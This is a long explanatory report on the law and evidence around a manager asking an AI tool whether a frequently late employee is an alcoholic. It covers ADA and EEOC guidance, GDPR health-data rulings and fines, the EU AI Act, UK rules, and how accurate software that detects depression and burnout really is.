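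**Discipline and dismissal.** A warning to an employee who is often late should record the dates, the times and the rule he broke, and leave out the manager's theory about why. If the company usually dismisses people for that much lateness, the ADA does not require a lighter penalty because he discloses alcoholism at the final meeting. If the usual penalty is a warning, firing him suggests that the company acted for some reason other than lateness. J. J. Keller's *Alcoholism*, a compliance guide, likewise says that an employer may discipline an employee with alcoholism for frequent lateness, but no more severely than it would others.

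If the company fires the employee, he normally has 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 if a state or local law also covers the claim. He would first have to suspect the reason, but he has never seen the manager's message, and the dismissal letter will probably mention only lateness.

### The EEOC's withdrawn AI documents

In May 2022 the EEOC published an account of how the ADA applies to AI, *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence to Assess Job Applicants and Employees*. A year later it issued a companion document on race and sex discrimination. In late January 2025, days after President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, the agency removed its AI documents from its website.

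In the 2022 document, the EEOC explained that an automated tool could break the ADA by asking questions likely to reveal a disability, or by seeking information about someone's health, when a human interviewer would not be allowed to do so. It gave the example of a chatbot that rejects every applicant who mentions a long gap in employment. If an applicant had stopped working to have medical treatment, the chatbot might screen her out because of a disability without asking about her health. The EEOC added that an employer could often be responsible for such a tool even if another company had designed or run it. The document dealt with software that questions or scores people directly, not software that advises a manager about someone else. However, a tool that told a manager what to ask could lead him to ask the same forbidden question.

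The document was technical assistance that explained the EEOC's reading of existing law and created no new duties, so removing it did not change the ADA. The statute itself limits inquiries, with no exception for questions posed or suggested by software, and employees can still sue after filing a charge, whatever the agency's current priorities. Employers lost a plain explanation with examples, the kind of text an AI assistant might also have used to answer their questions.

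The older disability guidance is more secure because the commissioners approved the 2000 document by vote, and it remains in effect until the agency rescinds or replaces it. However, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reported in October that the agency had withdrawn its 2012 advice on applicants with criminal records, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that it was close to scrapping decades-old guidelines meant to prevent unintentional discrimination in hiring. Neither change concerns health questions. If the EEOC did withdraw its disability guidance, the words "job-related and consistent with business necessity" would remain in the statute, but managers would have to work out from court decisions alone whether they may ask an employee about drinking.

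## What do European and British rules say about health information given to such a tool?

European data law applies as soon as a manager types a message about an employee's health, whereas American law mostly regulates what an employer asks an employee and how it then treats them. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers almost anything an organisation does by computer with information about an identifiable person, including storing it and sending it to another company. The GDPR would usually not apply if the manager said the same thing aloud and nobody recorded it.

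Most duties under the GDPR fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is normally the employer. A company that handles the data on the employer's behalf, such as an HR vendor, is a "processor", and the two need a contract that limits what the vendor may do with the data. If a manager uses a personal ChatGPT account, the employer has no such contract covering what the manager types. For the most serious breaches, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since changed parts of it.

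### When a guess counts as health data

The GDPR gives extra protection to data "concerning health", meaning personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. The definition is broad, and Thomas Helbing's *Data Concerning Health (Article 4(15) GDPR)* notes that it covers past and future health. The definition does not specify whether a manager's guess about an employee's health counts. The answer has to come from rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, but none of them concerns a manager's guess.

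The earliest of these rulings shows that a brief mention of an injury can count as health data. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, put up mildly humorous web pages about 18 of her colleagues. She mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds. The Swedish authorities fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), the reference to the foot was health data, and the exemption for purely personal or domestic activities did not cover the pages. A manager at home who consults a chatbot about a subordinate would have an even weaker claim to that exemption, because the purpose is work.

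Unlike Lindqvist's statement, which was a fact, "he must be an alcoholic" is an opinion. The CJEU dealt with opinions in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), in which a trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his marked script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. As it explained in its press release, the term covers opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The manager's message meets all three tests. It is about the man, the manager wrote it to decide what to do with him, and he may lose his job because of it.

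An opinion about someone can be personal data without getting the extra protection. In case C-184/20, the CJEU considered whether that protection covers facts that a reader has to deduce. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so a reader could work out a person's sexual orientation. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ruling brings data that indirectly reveal sensitive information under the stricter rules. The court also refused to read the protection of health data more narrowly. The GDPR protects data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health, which suggests a more direct link, but the court found that distinction inconsistent with the rest of the law.

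Later rulings went further. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* reports that in 2024 the court treated orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, against the advice of its Advocate General. The court did not require certainty that the customer was buying for themselves. In a 2023 case about Facebook, it had said that the ban on using sensitive data applies even if the information revealed is wrong, so an employer could not defend the message by showing that the man doesn't drink.

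Under these rulings, "he must be an alcoholic" is very probably health data, while the four late Mondays are ordinary personal data. The smell of alcohol is harder to classify. A court might see it as evidence of conduct, since someone can drink without being ill, but the manager offers it as evidence of alcoholism, which makes it hard to separate from the diagnosis.

Even if the manager leaves out the man's name, the message remains personal data for the employer, which can identify him from the attendance log. The CJEU held in 2025 that data without identifying details may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. Omitting the name may therefore reduce what the chatbot company knows about him, but the employer's own duties still apply.

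### Which exceptions an employer could use

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of health data, with exceptions. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9*, these include explicit consent, employment and social security obligations, vital interests, legal claims, and health care. The employer needs one of these exceptions and also one of the legal grounds required for using any personal data, such as a legitimate interest.

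Employers can rarely rely on the exception for consent. A person must give consent freely and be able to withdraw it without being penalised, and an employee who depends on the employer for wages may not feel able to refuse. For that reason, European data regulators consider consent an unsuitable basis for most uses of employee data. It can work where refusing has no bad consequences for the employee, for example if the company offers an optional health check. The exception does not apply in the running example, because nobody has asked the man for his consent.

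Employers use the exception for employment law most. It covers health data that an employer needs to carry out duties or exercise rights under employment law, provided that national law or a collective agreement authorises the processing and contains safeguards. An employer can rely on it to process a sick note or to record that a worker needs a later start because of a disability. An employer might also rely on it when a forklift driver appears drunk, because the employer has a duty to keep the warehouse safe. But an employer would struggle to show that it needed to send a chatbot a manager's theory about the medical cause of a worker's lateness, because it can deal with the lateness without such a theory.

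The exception for legal claims would probably cover an HR specialist who sends the company's lawyer a file about a threatened lawsuit. If it also covered a manager who is only wondering whether to dismiss someone, employers could use health data in almost any personnel matter, since almost any of them, like a dismissal, could lead to a claim.

The exception for occupational medicine allows an assessment of whether an employee is fit to work, but a professional bound by secrecy must carry it out or be responsible for it. A chatbot has no duty of secrecy, even when its reply reads like a doctor's. The vital interests exception covers emergencies in which the person cannot consent, such as when an employee collapses and a colleague tells the ambulance crew what the employee has taken.

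### Accuracy, minimisation and impact assessments

Even when an exception applies, the employer must keep the data accurate and use no more than it needs. The second duty is called "data minimisation". To get advice on a first conversation, the manager need only write, "A team member has been late on four of the last five Mondays. How should I raise it with him?" The allegation and the colleague's report do not help the manager find out why the man was late.

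Accuracy is harder to judge, because the sentence can accurately record what the manager thinks and still be false about the man. In *Nowak* the court accepted that a candidate could not use the right of correction to correct wrong answers after the exam, but could use it if the examiner's comments did not properly record the examiner's evaluation. By analogy, the man might not be able to make the employer delete a record that his manager once suspected alcoholism. He could ask to have his own account added, and object if a summary in his file changed "his manager suspects" to "has an alcohol problem". The employer would have to correct that summary even if software wrote it.

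The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them, before starting any processing likely to put people at high risk. Regulators list nine warning signs and advise an assessment when two or more are present. An HR agent connected to leave records could easily show three, because it uses health data, the data is about employees, who have little power to object, and the technology is new. The employer should do the assessment when it introduces the tool, not every time a manager asks a question. A manager who uses a personal account bypasses this step, so nobody will have decided in advance whether the tool should receive such questions.

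### Could the employee get the prompt and the answer?

The employee can probably get a copy of the manager's prompt and at least some of the tool's reply, if the employer holds them and he asks. Article 15 of the GDPR gives everyone the right to a copy of the personal data that a controller has about them, normally within a month. The manager's prompt is largely about the employee, so that part is his data. The reply may be only partly his data. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, the CJEU held that the facts about an applicant in an official's legal analysis were the applicant's personal data, but the analysis itself was not. On that reasoning, "this pattern is consistent with alcohol dependence" would be the employee's data, but a paragraph explaining the law on dismissal would not.

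BDK Advokati's *Nowak*, a law firm's note on later Irish proceedings in the same dispute, stresses that the right is to data, not documents. An employer could therefore hand over extracts, but the CJEU ruled in 2023 that the copy must be faithful and intelligible, and that this sometimes requires whole passages or documents. A list reading "attendance information; manager's comments" would not satisfy this.

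The employer may withhold or edit material to protect other people, and could fairly argue for removing the name of the colleague who smelled alcohol. It could not withhold the manager's theory just because the theory is embarrassing. The man can also ask who received his data, and another 2023 ruling generally entitles him to the recipients' names, which would include an AI vendor.

In practice, the employee may never make the request, because he doesn't know that the conversation took place. The GDPR requires controllers to tell people, usually within a month, when they obtain data about them from somebody else, but few employers are likely to do so after a chat. If the manager used a personal account, the employer may have no copy to hand over, and the chatbot company may be unable to tell that the conversation is about him if it doesn't name him. So the right works best against employers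 that provide an official tool and keep its logs.

### When advice becomes a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as dismissal clearly does. The exceptions are narrower when the decision uses health data, because the controller then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. For years, most companies could avoid Article 22 by having a person approve what the software proposed.

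The CJEU made that harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely someone was to repay a debt, and a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and the agency would have no duty to.

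An employer whose managers nearly always dismiss the people an HR agent recommends for dismissal would be in much the same position as that bank. The manager who asked a single question is in a less similar position. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, but managers may not respond consistently to a chatbot's replies. The reply also depends heavily on how the manager describes the situation, and this manager had reached a conclusion before typing. A literal reading of the ruling would require a court to find that the software company had decided to fire a man it didn't know about, and no court seems to have gone that far.

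European regulators' guidance on Article 22 gives a more practical test: the human must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must actually consider the relevant data. A manager who checks the log, hears the man's explanation and consults HR passes this test even if the final decision matches the chatbot's advice. A manager who emails the chatbot's dismissal letter five minutes after receiving it may fail.

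### National rules

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries set more specific rules for employee data, so the rules can differ between countries. Finland's Act on the Protection of Privacy in Working Life is among the strictest. Apart from cases covered by other laws, a Finnish employer may process health information only if it came from the employee, or from elsewhere with the employee's written consent. The employer must also need the information for one of a few listed purposes, such as paying sick pay or finding out whether an absence was justified. The manager's guess fails the first condition because it came neither from the employee nor from a source the employee had authorised.

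In Germany, works councils, which employees elect, can negotiate agreements on how the employer uses staff data. One agreement let a company send its parent company basic details, such as names and work email addresses, to test the HR system Workday. According to the law firm FGvW, the company also sent salaries, home addresses, dates of birth, marital status and tax numbers. The chairman of the works council sued for €3,000. PwC's *Compensation for breach of GDPR in case of works agreement* reports that the Federal Labour Court, after asking the EU's Court of Justice for guidance, decided that an employee may be entitled to compensation in such a case. In 2025 it awarded him €200, and he did not have to show that anyone had misused the data. An employer that tests an AI assistant on real personnel files runs a similar risk.

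### Two fines for managers' notes

Regulators have already punished employers for letting managers collect employees' health information. The two best-known German cases concerned the sort of notes that managers now type into AI assistants, though neither involved AI.

The larger case began at a service centre in Nuremberg run by the clothing retailer H&M. *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020), the Hamburg regulator's account republished by the EDPB, describes "Welcome Back Talks" that team leaders held with employees after holidays and sick leave, even short absences. The team leaders often wrote down symptoms and diagnoses afterwards. Some supervisors also learned about employees' family problems and religious beliefs in casual conversation and recorded what they heard. The practice had gone on since at least 2014, and up to 50 other managers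 could read some of the notes. H&M used the notes, with detailed performance evaluations, to build profiles of employees for decisions about their jobs.

The employees found out in October 2019, when a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for several hours and the press reported it. The regulator ordered H&M to freeze the drive and then hand it over, received about 60 gigabytes of data, and questioned witnesses. In 2020 it fined the company €35,258,707.95. It considered combining private details with records of people's work a particularly intensive intrusion on their rights. H&M apologised and agreed to pay the employees considerable compensation, and Reuters (2020) quoted its admission of "shortcomings at the service centre".

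The Berlin case is smaller but closer to the running example, because the managers were deciding whom to dismiss. Enforcement Tracker's *Humboldt Forum Service GmbH* identifies the employer, a cultural-sector company. From March to July 2021, a supervisor kept a table of everyone on probation, on management's instructions. The supervisor rated the continued employment of eleven people as "critical" or "very critical" and gave the reasons in a separate column. These included health problems that limited shift work, regular psychotherapy, and a possible interest in founding a works council, according to *Eine Liste mit Informationen über Beschäftigte in der Probezeit* (2023), a press release from the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, the city's data regulator.

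Many of the employees had volunteered this information so that the company could plan its shifts. The regulator held that this did not allow the employer to reuse it for another purpose. An employer may process data when considering whether to keep someone, but only data that are suitable, necessary and directly connected with performance or conduct at work. The fines totalled €215,000 and were not yet final when the regulator announced them. About €40,000 was for failing to involve the company's data protection officer, reporting a data breach late, and leaving the list out of the company's register of data uses. The regulator treated the use of health data without a legal basis as especially serious, but reduced the penalty because the company had cooperated and stopped the practice unprompted.

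Both regulators punished organised record-keeping, so one manager's question to a chatbot would probably not bring a fine of this size. The comparison is stronger for an AI coach that stores what hundreds of managers have told it about their teams, because it could hold much the same material as H&M's network drive. The Berlin regulator's reasoning also covers a manager who learns about an employee's therapy while arranging shifts and later mentions it when asking an assistant whom to let go. It may help the employer that some AI coaches hide each manager's conversations from other managers, whereas dozens of managers could read the notes at H&M.

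### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for others that it classes as "high-risk".

#### The ban on reading emotions at work

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). At first sight, the ban could cover an assistant that tells a manager that an employee sounds depressed.

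The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban more narrowly, as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, way of walking or typing rhythm. Software that infers emotion from the *content* of written text falls outside it. The ban therefore appears not to apply if the manager pastes in the employee's emails and asks whether he seems depressed, although a program that reached the same conclusion from his typing rhythm would be illegal.

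The article containing the ban does not mention biometric data. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from such data, using the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" so that the related rules have the same scope. This is a sensible reading, but the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, and the CJEU could disagree. OpenAI's customer guidance forbids inferring emotions at work and does not mention the biometric limit.

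The European Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. The exception covers therapeutic uses of approved medical devices and genuine dangers to life and health. It does not cover general stress monitoring or systems intended to detect burnout or depression at work. An employer may measure stress in someone who handles dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the results to judge performance.

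The Commission does not count physical states such as pain, fatigue or illness as emotions, so a camera that warns a tired driver is allowed. By that logic, the ban would probably not cover software that checks someone's walk for signs of drunkenness, although it would cover software that analyses their voice for sadness. The drunkenness software would still have to comply with the GDPR.

#### High-risk tools

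The high-risk list includes AI systems intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal, and for monitoring or evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission explained how it interprets this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The draft counts a system as making decisions even when a person formally takes them, if that person "significantly relies" on the output. It gives punctuality as an example of behaviour.

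It also exempts some tools from the high-risk duties. A system may qualify if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or only improves work that a person has finished, provided that it does not profile people. The table applies the draft to tools like those in the running example. The first, third and fourth rows are close to the Commission's examples, and the others are inferences from the draft's text.

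| What the tool does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Compiles attendance records into a monthly report, without flagging anyone | No |
| Regularly alerts managers to employees who are often late | Probably yes |
| Polishes the wording of a promotion report after the manager has decided | No |
| Warns a worker, and nobody else, about a possible mistake | No |
| Assesses an employee's lateness and recommends dismissal | Yes |

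Whether a general chatbot counts as high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for, not on what one manager does with it. The European Commission proposes to judge that intent from the provider's advertising, instructions and contracts. If the provider presents the system there as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as intended under the draft. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples promoted it. Read literally, this could make many popular chatbots high-risk, and providers have reason to oppose it. An employer can also take on a provider's duties by changing a tool's purpose, for instance by setting up a general model to recommend who should face discipline.

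The draft is not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that consultation on it ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

The Act's high-risk duties have not begun, because the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Act also generally exempts systems on the market before the cut-off date unless their design changes significantly, so some current HR tools may avoid the duties for longer.

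Once the duties apply, an employer using a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell workers and their representatives before introducing the system, and tell the person concerned when it uses the system to help make a decision about him. Someone dismissed with the system's help could also demand an explanation of its role in the decision. This would help the man with the late Mondays more than anything else in the Act, because he would learn that an AI tool had been involved. The transparency rule that has applied since August 2026 does not cover him, because it requires chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and the user here is his manager.

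The 2026 amendments also softened a duty on training. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but, according to Lewis Silkin, no longer have to guarantee that each person understands it well enough.

### A stricter rule for platform workers

The EU has banned health inference more directly, but only for people who work through digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps. The 2024 Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer their health, including chronic illness. The ban is not limited to biometric data, so it also covers conclusions drawn from messages or missed shifts. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees, and it applies from recruitment onwards. The directive also requires a human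 to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If the man delivered meals for an app, its software could not lawfully infer a drinking problem from his missing Monday shifts. In an ordinary office, he has no equivalent protection and must rely on the GDPR's general rules. Even for couriers, the ban applies to the platform's automated systems and may not cover a supervisor who types a guess into an outside chatbot.

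### British rules

Article 9 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* still restricts the use of health data. An employer relying on the employment law exception must usually have a written policy explaining how it complies and how long it keeps the data. Because British disability law excludes alcohol addiction, the man may have a stronger complaint about what his manager typed into the tool than about discrimination.

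The Information Commissioner, the British data regulator, is somewhat more lenient about guesses than the CJEU. Under the Commissioner's guidance, whether an inference counts as health information depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation is deliberately drawing it or means to treat someone differently because of it. A passing thought that somebody looks unwell may not count, but the manager's message does on this test, because the manager names a condition and asks about dismissal.

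In separate 2023 guidance on workers' health, the Commissioner recommends keeping sickness records apart from absence records. An absence record shows that someone was away and may give sickness as the reason, while a sickness record contains the medical details. An employer can set an HR agent's permissions so that managers see only the absence record. The Commissioner also advises against relying on workers' consent, for much the same reasons as EU regulators, and accepts alcohol and drug testing mainly where safety requires it.

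Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an employer now has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search when an employee asks for his data. The search would normally include an official AI tool in which the manager is known to have discussed him, but perhaps not every chat by every manager in a large company.

The Act also replaced Article 22. British employers can now automate significant decisions much more freely, provided that they tell the person and let him make his case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated when it has no "meaningful human involvement". The old restrictions largely remain for decisions based even partly on health data. With those safeguards, and subject to employment law, a British company could therefore let software dismiss people based on an attendance log. If the software also considered the manager's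 remark about alcoholism, the company would generally need the man's explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest.

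## Can software tell that an employee is ill or addicted?

Software can detect signs of depression better than chance, but in an ordinary workforce most of the people it flags will not be depressed. There is less evidence on addiction, because researchers have mostly studied whether software can tell that someone is drunk or high at the time of the test.

A manager can get an inference about an employee's health in three ways. The manager can suggest that the employee is ill or addicted, and an assistant can agree. An assistant with access to company systems can draw the inference by combining records such as absences, leave, benefits claims and messages. Or the employer can buy a product that looks for signs of distress or impairment in people's voices, typing, chats or smartwatch data.

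In the running example, the suspicion comes from the manager. If a general chatbot replies that the pattern is "consistent with alcohol dependence", it adds no evidence. The pattern is also consistent with other explanations, such as unreliable trains. A manager who treats the reply as a second opinion is counting the same four Mondays as evidence twice.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Researchers usually report two figures for a detection tool. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. But a manager looking at a flagged name needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who really have the condition. It depends on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is in the group:

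positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 staff for a condition that 8% of them have, using a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 80 people who have the condition, the tool flags 64 and misses 16. Of the 920 who don't, it wrongly flags 92. So 64 of the 156 flags, or 41%, are correct. If 2% of the staff have the condition, the same tool flags 16 people correctly and 98 wrongly, so 14% of its flags are correct.

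The tool's flags are right much more often when the condition is common. *Passive AI Detection of Stress and Burnout Among Frontline Workers* gives a burnout rate of 39% among public health workers worldwide. At 40% prevalence, 84% of the flags would be right.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. At 8% prevalence, the tool classifies 892 of the 1,000 people correctly, so the vendor could truthfully advertise it as 89% accurate. A tool that never flagged anyone would score even higher, at 92%.

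### Predicting illness from company records

The best test of this approach on employees comes from Japan, where workplaces with 50 or more staff must offer a yearly stress questionnaire. Inoue, Nagata and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting mental health–related sick leave using stress check data*, linked the answers to personnel records at 14 related companies, most of them in machinery. They built a model to predict who would take at least a month off for mental health reasons the following year. Physicians determined the reason for each absence. The researchers trained the model on data from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 22,158 employees in 2024.

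At one cut-off, the model had 82.5% sensitivity and 70.8% specificity. It flagged 47 of the 57 people who went on leave and about 6,450 who did not. Only 0.7% of its flags were right, because so few people took such leave. A stricter cut-off raised that to 1.3% but missed four in five of the people who took leave. Some of the people wrongly flagged may have been unwell without taking a month off, so the model was probably better at finding distress than these figures suggest.

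Inoue and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who went on leave than to a random person who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, a perfect model has an AUC of 1, and theirs reached 0.819. Muroi and Doki (2026), in *Comment on "Predicting mental health–related sick leave using stress check data"*, objected that a model can have a high AUC even when very few of the people it flags go on leave. They calculated that the looser cut-off would flag about 29% of the workforce, and suggested using the scores to set priorities or to offer everyone flagged something light, such as a self-monitoring tool.

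They also compared the result with *Machine learning prediction of long-term sickness absence due to mental disorders* (Iwasaki, Deguchi and colleagues, 2025), which covered absences of at least 90 days among Japanese local government staff. The best of several machine learning models had an average precision of 0.040, meaning that about 4% of its flags were right, averaged over the possible cut-offs.

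An HR agent would usually have weaker data than either team. Six of the seven predictors in Inoue and colleagues' final model were employees' own answers about things like anxiety and sleep, and the seventh was age. Models perform worse without such answers. *A machine learning approach to behavioral signals of burnout* describes earlier attempts to detect burnout in physicians from logs of their electronic health record use. The logs alone gave an AUC of about 0.58 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. Adding personal traits or earlier burnout scores, which come from asking people how they feel, raised the AUC to about 0.83.

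### Reading messages, voices and watches

HR Brew's *Burnout tech seeks to identify signs of workers mental distress* (2022) described software that already looked for burnout in Microsoft Teams, Slack and email. Ordinary sentiment software misreads jargon. It scores "kill" and "execute" as negative, though programmers routinely use both words about processes. *BurnRiSc* (2026), a screening method for people who write open-source software, uses a model adapted to their language. When its developers checked 90 messages by hand, about 68% of those with high scores expressed exhaustion or disengagement. Sarcasm caused the most false alarms. Even a correct match shows only that someone wrote a weary message, which many people do without being burned out.

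Voice analysis has more evidence behind it. People in a depressive episode tend to speak more slowly, hesitate more and pause for longer, and software can measure this. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested a product from Kintsugi, a company where three of the five authors worked. They recruited 14,898 adults through social media, asked them "How was your day?" and compared at least 25 seconds of each answer with the person's result on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Among people whose recordings were not used to train it, the tool correctly flagged 71.3% of those who screened positive on the questionnaire (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 73.5% of those who did not (its specificity). Those two figures exclude a fifth of the recordings, which were set aside as too uncertain to classify. The tool missed about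 four in ten of the men who screened positive.

About 69% of the tool's positive results were right, in a group of volunteers where just over 45% had high depression scores. At a prevalence of 8.6%, the study's figure for major depressive episodes in the United States, about 20% of positive results would be right. According to the study, the tool is not meant to screen or diagnose people on its own.

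The PHQ-9 is also an imperfect measure of depression. In *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) say that its sensitivity and specificity are both about 85% against a diagnostic interview at the usual cut-off. They tested a later Kintsugi model on people outside its training population. Its AUC was about 0.71 on two collections of recorded interviews with adults. On pregnant women, it fell to 0.51, no better than guessing, when they used a shortened PHQ-9 as the standard. It rose to 0.645 when they used a questionnaire with more questions about mood and fewer about bodily symptoms. Pregnancy and night shifts can both cause tiredness and poor sleep without depression, so a tool that works on the general public may not work on warehouse staff.

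Some voice models may partly learn to recognise individual speakers instead of illness. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, found that three models were much more accurate on speakers who also appeared in the training recordings than on new speakers. An employer would use such a tool on new speakers.

The most realistic test avoided that flaw. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested a model from Ellipsis Health, whose staff were among the authors, on 2,007 real calls between health-plan members and case managers. The model used the words and sound of the calls, with the depression questions cut out. Its AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83, including on 671 calls from new speakers whose depression scores the company did not have. But these callers were talking to someone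 about their health, and employees on a sales call would probably reveal less.

One voice study did use employees. In *Development of an objective early detection model for depressive symptoms*, Tani, Takao and colleagues (2025) used ESAS, a commercial system from ES Japan, to analyse the customer calls of 62 workers at a Japanese call centre. Some authors worked for ES Japan, but according to the paper they took no part in the analysis. The model was meant to predict which workers would have high scores on a depression questionnaire a month later. It had 64.9% sensitivity and 82.6% specificity, but the team did not test it on a separate group of workers. Nineteen of the 62 already had high scores at the start, so the model may have been detecting existing symptoms more than predicting new ones.

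Smartwatches produced the highest accuracy figures, but in the weakest test. *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data* (Ayres, Quaye and colleagues, 2026) reported 91% sensitivity and 89% specificity among 41 clinicians who wore watches for three months. Only nine of them counted as not burned out, and the model classified eight of those nine correctly, so the true specificity could be anywhere from 52% to 100%. All 17 clinicians who worked in the hospital counted as burned out, and the nine who were not burned out all worked in urgent care, so the model may have learned to tell hospital shifts from urgent care shifts. The researchers also used the whole group's results to choose 122 of 756 measurements before they tested the model, which tends to make a model look better than it is.

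| Study | People | Standard for the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoue and colleagues | 22,158 employees | A month or more of mental health leave | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| Tani and colleagues | 62 employees | Depression questionnaire | 64.9% | 82.6% |
| Ayres and colleagues | 41 employees | Burnout questionnaire | 91% | 89% |
| Mazur and colleagues | 3,536 online volunteers | Depression questionnaire | 71.3% | 73.5% |

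Companies have marketed voice analysis to employers anyway. HLTH (2025) presented Sonde Health's voice technology as a way to find health issues early and maintain productivity. Kintsugi has closed and released its models for others to build on. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, its founder, Chang, attributed the closure to timing and luck. The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) describes voice analysis for diagnosis as not yet ready for use in practice. EU employers would also have to consider the ban on inferring emotions from voices at work.

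Most research on drinking concerns single episodes. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* describes a month-long study of young adults in which the day of the week, screen time and number of key presses were associated with heavy drinking. The phone data helped to identify when participants drank, but because they all had a history of hazardous drinking, the data could not be used to tell whether a stranger had a drinking problem.

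### How far should the late Mondays and the smell move a belief?

Each fact in the manager's message has several ordinary explanations. The man may hand over his children on Monday mornings, or have a sleep disorder that makes it hard to get up early after a weekend of late nights. A new medication could make him drowsy. Diabetes could explain both facts. Low blood sugar can slow someone down in the morning, and a serious lack of insulin can cause fruity breath that people mistake for alcohol. The smell could also come from mouthwash, hand gel or a liquid medicine that contains alcohol. He may also have had a few drinks on Sunday night without being addicted.

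How much a fact should change a belief depends on how many times more likely the fact is if the belief is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio and multiply the starting odds by it. The national rate of alcohol use disorder is about one in eleven, which gives starting odds of 1 to 10. Suppose that being late on four Mondays out of five is three times as likely for someone with the disorder as for someone without it. The odds become 3 to 10, or a 23% chance. If the reported smell is also three times as likely, the odds become 9 to 10, or a 47% chance.

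Both threes are invented, and there seem to be no good measurements to replace them. With twos, the chance would be 29%. The calculation also treats the two facts as independent, but a colleague who has noticed the lateness may be quicker to think of alcohol. With either set of numbers, the facts are far too weak to conclude that "he must be an alcoholic".

The colleague's report deserves particular caution, because even professionals often misjudge intoxication. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare* (Smith, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies in which emergency staff wrongly judged between 17% and about a third of sober patients to be intoxicated. In one study, staff made this mistake more often with patients who looked dishevelled, young, male or poor. Experience did not reliably help. *Observer bias in medical evaluations* (Kuepper and Hartung, 2026) studied 1,458 examinations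 by 14 experienced physicians who assess suspects for the German police. Six of the physicians gave impairment ratings that had little or no correlation with the suspects' blood alcohol levels.

More records would not help the manager much unless they helped distinguish between these explanations. Lateness on other weekdays would weaken the theory about weekend drinking, and a note of a changed childcare arrangement might rule it out. The manager would probably learn more by asking the man why he was late.

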